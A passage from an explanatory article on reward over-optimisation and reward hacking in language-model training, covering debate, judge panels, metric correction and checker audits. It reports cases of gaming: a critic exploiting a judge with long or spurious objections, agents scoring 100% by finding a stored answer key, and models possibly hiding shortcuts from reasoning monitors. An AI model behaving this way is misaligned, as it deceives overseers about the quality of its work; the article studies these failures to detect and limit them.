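
The original hope for debate was that each side would point out the other's errors. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign of this. They compared several formats, averaging the judge's accuracy over all checkpoints:

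| What the judge considers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One advocate for one answer | 68 |
| An advocate for each answer, judged separately | 72 |
| An advocate for each answer, judged together | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

Most of the 9-point difference came from hearing a case for both answers and being able to compare them. The last step, which let the speakers respond to each other, added only 2 points. Debates with one speech per side and no responses led to equally accurate verdicts.

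Comparing two debaters helps because some tricks work equally well for right and wrong answers. If both debaters repeat themselves confidently, the effects on the judge roughly cancel, and the verdict depends more on the evidence. With a lone advocate, nothing offsets the repetition. Debaters facing an opponent are still tempted to use a successful trick, since giving it up may lose them the debate, but a bare assertion is less convincing next to a direct quotation.

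This explanation holds only if there is evidence that the judge can recognise. In these debates, the judge lacked only access to the story, and a quotation filled that gap. A judge that cannot follow a proof may gain less from seeing two arguments about it. The 4-point improvement was also small, though statistically clear.

### Later tests of debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of DPO to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. A weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, evaluated each solution by voting eight times on whether it was correct. The team knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

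Without a critic, the judge's score kept rising while the share of correct solutions rose and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic earned whatever share of the votes the solver lost. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% for training on the true answers.

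Accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining, which matters more than the 2-point gain at the peak because it makes the choice of stopping point less critical. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to solutions, so some of the apparent protection against decline may come from slower training.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the judge favoured longer criticisms, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones until it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also prevented some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions improved while the critic learned to win with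 spurious objections.

Studies comparing how well judges decide after a debate and after hearing a single advocate have given mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that all five types of judge it tested on factual claims were more accurate with debate, by up to 19 percentage points. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports results in favour of debate, in a format where a critic may agree with the proposed solution.

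*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 was no more accurate as a judge when it heard a debate than when it heard a lone advocate. It often did better before hearing any arguments. After hearing a lone advocate, it switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 11.5% of cases and from a wrong answer to a right one in only 3.7%. Adding an opponent therefore doesn't guarantee more accurate judging, and developers should check that arguments help their particular judge before training a generator on its verdicts.

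### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour. A model trained against such a monitor might learn to hide a shortcut instead of avoiding it. Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that the written reasoning stays useful for monitoring, according to its safety report for the Gemini 4 Argon model, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). This is a precaution, not a measured case of over-optimisation. DPO would carry a similar risk if a judge marked texts down for admitting a shortcut, because the winner would then often be a text that took the shortcut without mentioning it.

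## How can over-optimisation be detected and limited?

A developer can detect over-optimisation with a *held-out evaluator*, which is a metric, judge model or group of people not used in training.

A held-out evaluator helps little if it shares the training evaluator's errors, as the translation metrics showed. If the training evaluator overrates long answers by 0.2 and the held-out evaluator overrates them by 0.15, a generator that has only learned to write longer answers will score higher on both. The developer may then take the rise in the held-out score as confirmation that the generator has improved.

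### Do two evaluators make different errors?

Evaluators from different developers can still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses with known winners. Each evaluator was right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. In a wider comparison, the errors of leading evaluators from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading evaluator and a small open model was only 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time.

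A program or a person is therefore usually a better check on a judge model than another judge model is. However, *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating by programming agents, found that held-out software tests help detect cheating but are not foolproof.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) suggests adding test cases that no honest system can pass. The idea came from a mistake in a set of 47 contract reviews, where the answer key called an ordinary full stop a fatal violation. Some agents still scored 100% because they had found the answer key in stored files. Without access to the files, they scored 68.1%. Such cases reveal leaked answers, but not subtler ways of pleasing an evaluator.

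### Correcting a metric with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues designed MintAdjust to estimate what score a metric would have given a system's translations if it had not influenced them. In their main test, they corrected COMET in three steps:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET and four other metrics.
2. Fit a model that predicts the COMET score from the other four scores. (They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.)
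3. Score the suspect translations with the four other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score instead of the real one.

For example, COMET may give a translation 90, while the translation's scores on the other four metrics resemble those of ordinary translations that COMET gives 86. MintAdjust then gives it about 86. This method needs no human ratings, but it does not remove errors that all the metrics share.

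The test used 11 language pairs from WMT24, a 2024 translation competition. One entry, Tower-v2, used COMET to select its output. It came first on every language pair by the automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. The table shows how closely the confidence that one system was better than another, based on each metric's scores, matched the confidence based on human ratings, with 1 as a perfect match. Every comparison is between Tower-v2 and another system, and the last column covers only the comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

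| Metric | All systems | High-quality systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust's lead over COMET was tiny across all systems (0.8278 against 0.8277) and small among the best ones. Replacing COMET with another single metric made the rankings worse, so an evaluator that wasn't used in training doesn't necessarily measure the result more accurately.

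Other versions of MintAdjust reached up to 0.866, but Pombal and colleagues compared them on the same test data, so the best figure may be partly luck. They did not test the method on preference training, and they say suitable human ratings for that are lacking.

### What does a small human check add?

People can measure the evaluator's error directly if they rate a random sample of the texts. The corrected average is

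$$\text{average judge score on all texts} + \text{average of (human rating} - \text{judge score) on the sample}$$

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to search results. In a hypothetical example, a judge model scores thousands of texts from a generator before and after training, and people rate 200 from each stage.

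| | Judge's average | Correction from the sample | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.68 |
| After training | 0.85 | −0.21 | 0.64 |

If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, each correction has a standard error of about 0.02. The sample is too small to prove that the texts got worse, but it clearly shows that most of the judge's reported gain of 0.15 isn't real. The developer needs to collect new ratings after training, because reusing the old correction would have given 0.83.

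*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested a related method on five systems and 4,961 prompts. The method uses a small sample of trusted labels to convert a cheap judge's scores into predictions of the trusted scores. With trusted labels for 5% of the texts, it ranked 99% of system pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The conversion worked for most of the systems but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose average trusted score was 0.31 below the prediction. A small sample of trusted labels from that system revealed the error. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method predicts human ratings.

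A judge model doesn't always save much human work. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), judge scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings, so combining the two could reduce the standard error by only about 4%.

The human sample must also be separate from any data used to improve the judge. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality until it gave exactly the reference score for 80% of 15 software directories. On the full set of 54, the figure was 51.9%. (A model calibrated on human scores had labelled most of the larger set.)

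### Can a developer find the flaws before training?

A flaw can spread only if the generator sometimes produces it and the evaluator accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a flaw's *exposure* as the expected number of flawed texts that earn a reward in each training step. This is the rate at which the generator produces the flaw, multiplied by the rate at which the evaluator accepts it and the number of texts per step.

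Suppose a generator writes 256 texts per step. One flaw appears in 2% of them, and the judge misses it 60% of the time, so its exposure (the expected number of missed cases per step) is about 3.1. Another flaw appears in 0.5% of the texts, and the judge misses it 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 1.2. The first flaw is likely to spread sooner, although the judge is better at catching it.

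Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model on mathematics, with judge models that sometimes accepted empty answers, such as a single bracket. A flaw took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. Exposure did not predict which flaws would take over later in a run.

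The team had deliberately added the flaws to the SFT data because they were very rare in the original model (19 in 174,760 responses). The flaws became established only on hard problems, where a flawed answer is often the only one the judge accepts. The same could happen in DPO, because the flawed answer would then be the preferred one in every pair for that problem. This has not been tested, and the method can only check for flaws that the developer has thought of.

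### How much improvement does a larger beta cost?

A developer can train models with several values of beta and choose between them with the held-out evaluator. The invented example by Wahi, in which evaluator A overrates two rare texts out of five, shows the trade-off. The formula for the best generator gives these averages:

| Beta | Evaluator's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.31 |
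| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Choosing beta by the evaluator's score would give 0.05 and lose about three quarters of the possible gain. An overly cautious beta of 0.5 avoids the decline but gives up about 40% of the gain.

The best beta depends on the evaluator, the data and the model, so a developer has to try several values, as Rafailov and colleagues did, instead of copying one from another project. Each additional value requires another training run, though offline runs can all use the same scored pairs.

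### When should training stop?

Early stopping limits over-optimisation within a single run. Rafailov and colleagues' weakly restrained models mostly peaked after about a quarter of the data. Most methods in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* peaked after 30–40% of the data with beta at 0.01. Saving checkpoints only at the end of each pass through the data would have missed both peaks.

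Stopping training exactly at the peak keeps all of that run's improvement, but noise in the measured win rates makes the peak hard to find. Suppose each win rate has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, as in the tests by Rafailov and colleagues. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the one with the highest measured win rate will, on average, appear about 4.8 points better than it is. The developer should therefore measure the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

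A developer who has already trained several models can also choose among them using a better score, such as the length-controlled score for X-ray reports.

### Importance weighting

Offline DPO keeps learning from old texts even when the current model would no longer write them. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each pair by the factor by which training has changed the probability of writing both texts:

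$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},\ \epsilon\right)$$

(The 2025 paper prints max instead of min, but its description makes clear that $\epsilon$ is an upper limit.) In the worked DPO pair, training raised the winner's log-probability by 4 and lowered the loser's by 6, so the weight is $e^{4-6} = 0.14$. After much more training, the changes were +6 and −14, so the weight fell to 0.0003 and the pair has almost no further influence.

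The limit is needed because small changes in token probability multiply over a long text. If each of 200 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the text becomes about 190 million times more likely. In the experiments, a limit of about 2.7 worked best.

The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise posts and treated a reward model's score as the true goal. With beta at 0.01, the score peaked and then declined under ordinary DPO, while under the weighted version it kept improving or levelled off. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 judged the weighted version better than the preferred responses in 74.0% of comparisons, against 71.1% for ordinary DPO. The weighted version also did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2 (6.3% against 5.8%), but the stronger penalty proposed in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* reached 6.9%.

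In these tests, importance weighting didn't reduce the final improvement, but it makes the model learn less and less from the existing pairs. It can't correct wrong labels and, unlike online training, adds no new pairs.

### Does a group of evaluators work better?

An ensemble scores each text with several evaluators and combines the results. If three evaluators give a text 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7, but a cautious developer might use the minimum, 0.3. With the minimum, a generator gains little from exploiting flaws in only one or two evaluators. Ensembles require extra computation, and using the minimum may also reject a good text that one evaluator underrates.

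Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in experiments that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", and *PIRA* (2025) also describes the protection as partial. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when they share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning. The paper also argues that estimating the members' shared error requires information from outside the ensemble, because an error they all make causes no disagreement.

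Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Their main panel had ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, so it was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The formula implies that adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this equivalent number above $1/\rho$, or about 4.9. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items.

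More independent panels of judges aren't always more accurate. A panel of six leading judges and five small open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time. A panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but its majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time.

None of these panels was tested on a generator trained against it. Such training would favour texts on which most of the judges are wrong, so the panels may protect less well in practice than they did in these tests.

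### Updating the evaluator with the generator

As a generator improves, its answers become more alike, and a fixed evaluator may no longer be able to tell them apart. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) addresses this with a second model that reads all the answers to a prompt and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A frozen model checks every answer against the list. An answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

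The model that writes the criteria learns from two rewards. The first favours criteria that separate the current answers. If a share $v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is $v(1-v)$, which is 0.25 when half of them meet it and 0 when all do. The second favours criteria that put a set of older, already ranked answers in the right order. Without this second reward, the model could be rewarded for criteria that have nothing to do with quality.

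The developers used GRPO to train the generator, Qwen3-8B, with scores from different evaluators:

| Source of the training scores | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5 | 9.0 |
| Reward model, 70 billion parameters | 35.2 | 10.3 |
| Reward model, 27 billion | 50.6 | 15.3 |
| Criteria written without seeing the answers, 235 billion | 58.5 | 15.7 |
| DynamicRubric, 8 billion | 67.1 | 21.0 |

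This comparison shows the benefit of writing criteria for the specific answers being judged. To test the effect of updating the evaluator, the developers ran the second round once with the old evaluator and once with the updated one. The updated evaluator improved the generator on all four writing and conversation tests, and by more than the old one did. Training the evaluator further on answers from the original generator sometimes made it worse.

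Language models judged the benchmark results. A trial in WeChat's search service also found significant increases in searches, time spent and positive user behaviour, although the developers don't publish the figures. The extra calls to the evaluator slow training down. Training could still over-optimise against the frozen checking model, and the training runs in the experiments are too short to rule this out.

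### When a working checker looks broken

Updating can also damage an evaluator that was working well. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how this happens when success requires two conditions and a separate checker scores one of them.

A solution to a mathematics problem might count as successful only if the final answer is correct and appears in a box, while a format checker scores whether there is a box. A developer might check whether the checker still works by testing how well its scores separate successful solutions from failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

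Some failures have no box, and a good format checker scores these below the successes. Others have a box with a wrong answer in it, which the format checker isn't supposed to detect. If $q$ is the share of failures that have a box, then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $A_{\text{own}}$ is the AUC for separating successes from failures without a box, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUC for separating successes from failures with one. A perfect format checker has an $A_{\text{own}}$ of 1. It gives every boxed solution the same score, so successes tie with boxed failures and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.5.

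When the generator has learned to use boxes, most of the remaining failures are wrong answers in boxes. With $q$ at 0.96, even the perfect checker scores only

$$0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.5 = 0.52$$

Cieślak and Łubiński observed this in a model trained with DPO on problems from GSM8K:

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of solutions that succeed | 0.302 | 0.647 |
| Share with the right format | 0.42 | 0.98 |
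| Share of failures with the right format ($q$) | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Format checker's AUC | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Format checker's AUC on its own failures ($A_{\text{own}}$) | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The overall AUC fell almost to chance, although the checker did its job nearly as well as before. The low AUC correctly reflects that format no longer helps to identify successful solutions. But it does not measure how well the checker recognises a missing box, because with $q$ at 0.96, an AUC of 0.506 is compatible with any $A_{\text{own}}$ from 0 to 1.

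A falling AUC can also have a real cause. In a simulated engine-design task, another model learned to produce designs that the feasibility checker wrongly accepted. The checker predicted that 99.99% of them were feasible, but only 1.8% were. The developer has to test how well the checker predicts its own condition to tell the two cases apart.

Choosing between checkers by overall AUC can favour the worse one. Among designs from a generator trained with DPO, an imperfect feasibility checker had an AUC of 0.532, while a perfect one had 0.515. The imperfect checker's scores happened to contain a little information about the other condition for success.

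### Keeping the old failures

The most harmful response to a low AUC is to retrain the checker on new samples labelled by overall success. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on programs for processing heart recordings, which had to stay within time and memory limits. The original checker recognised violations of these limits perfectly. They retrained it in three ways and used each version to help pick one of 16 programs. The table shows the worst of four settings. Even a perfect checker would have picked a program that breaks the limits about 15% of the time, because some sets of 16 contained no valid program.

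| Checker | AUC for the limits | Chosen programs that break the limits (%) | Chosen programs that succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 15.1 | 49.5 |
| New samples, labelled by overall success | 0.567 | 20.6 | 44.7 |
| New samples, labelled by the limits | 0.765 | 17.7 | 47.8 |
| The same, plus samples from the generator before DPO | 1.000 | 15.1 | 49.5 |

Training on labels for overall success damaged the checker in all four settings. Correct labels for the limits helped but were not enough in this setting, because the improved generator produced too few violations for the checker to learn from. Adding the same number of older samples, which contained many violations, prevented the damage.

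In a smaller test on emotions in text, Cieślak and Łubiński trained a checker on only eight examples of the kind of failure it was meant to detect, and its AUC was 0.545. Adding 80 random examples hardly changed the AUC, while adding 80 more examples of that kind of failure raised it to 0.606.

The fix is therefore to keep examples of every failure the checker must recognise, including those the generator no longer makes. These examples are also useful for testing. When $q$ is 0.96, a developer would have to inspect about 1,000 new failures to find 40 without a box, but could take 40 from an old collection immediately.

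These experiments used small checkers, not large language models, and the original checker for the heart programs had no faults to correct. They show that keeping old failures can prevent forgetting, but not how best to combine them with new ones when the evaluator also needs to improve. DynamicRubric's older ranked answers may offer similar protection, though the paper does not test this.

### A procedure for developers

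1. Before training, sample a few thousand texts and count the known flaws. Test how often the evaluator accepts each one, and fix those with the highest exposure first. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, these were the first to take hold.
2. Set aside test inputs and choose a held-out evaluator of a different type from the training evaluator. Hossain and colleagues found that judge models from different companies share many errors.
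3. Train with several values of beta and save checkpoints from the first tenth of the data onwards. Rafailov and colleagues found that weakly restrained models often peaked after about a quarter.
4. At each checkpoint, record both evaluators' scores, the length of the texts and the KL divergence. Look closely at any checkpoint where the two scores move in opposite directions or the length changes sharply, as it did in the X-ray reports.
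5. Ask people to rate about 200 random texts from the starting model and from each of the best two or three checkpoints. Landesberg and Narayan's unhelpful system shows why a correction from one model may not work for another.
6. If quality peaks early, return to the best checkpoint, then try a larger beta or importance weighting. Train on new samples only if the evaluator is still accurate on them. In Nvidia's experiments, online training with a fitted reward model did worse than offline training.
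7. When retraining an evaluator, include its old failures and test each part on the condition it is meant to check. This prevented the damage that Cieślak and Łubiński observed.
8. Measure the final model on inputs that played no part in any earlier choice. Wahi's code judge matched 80% of the scores used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set.
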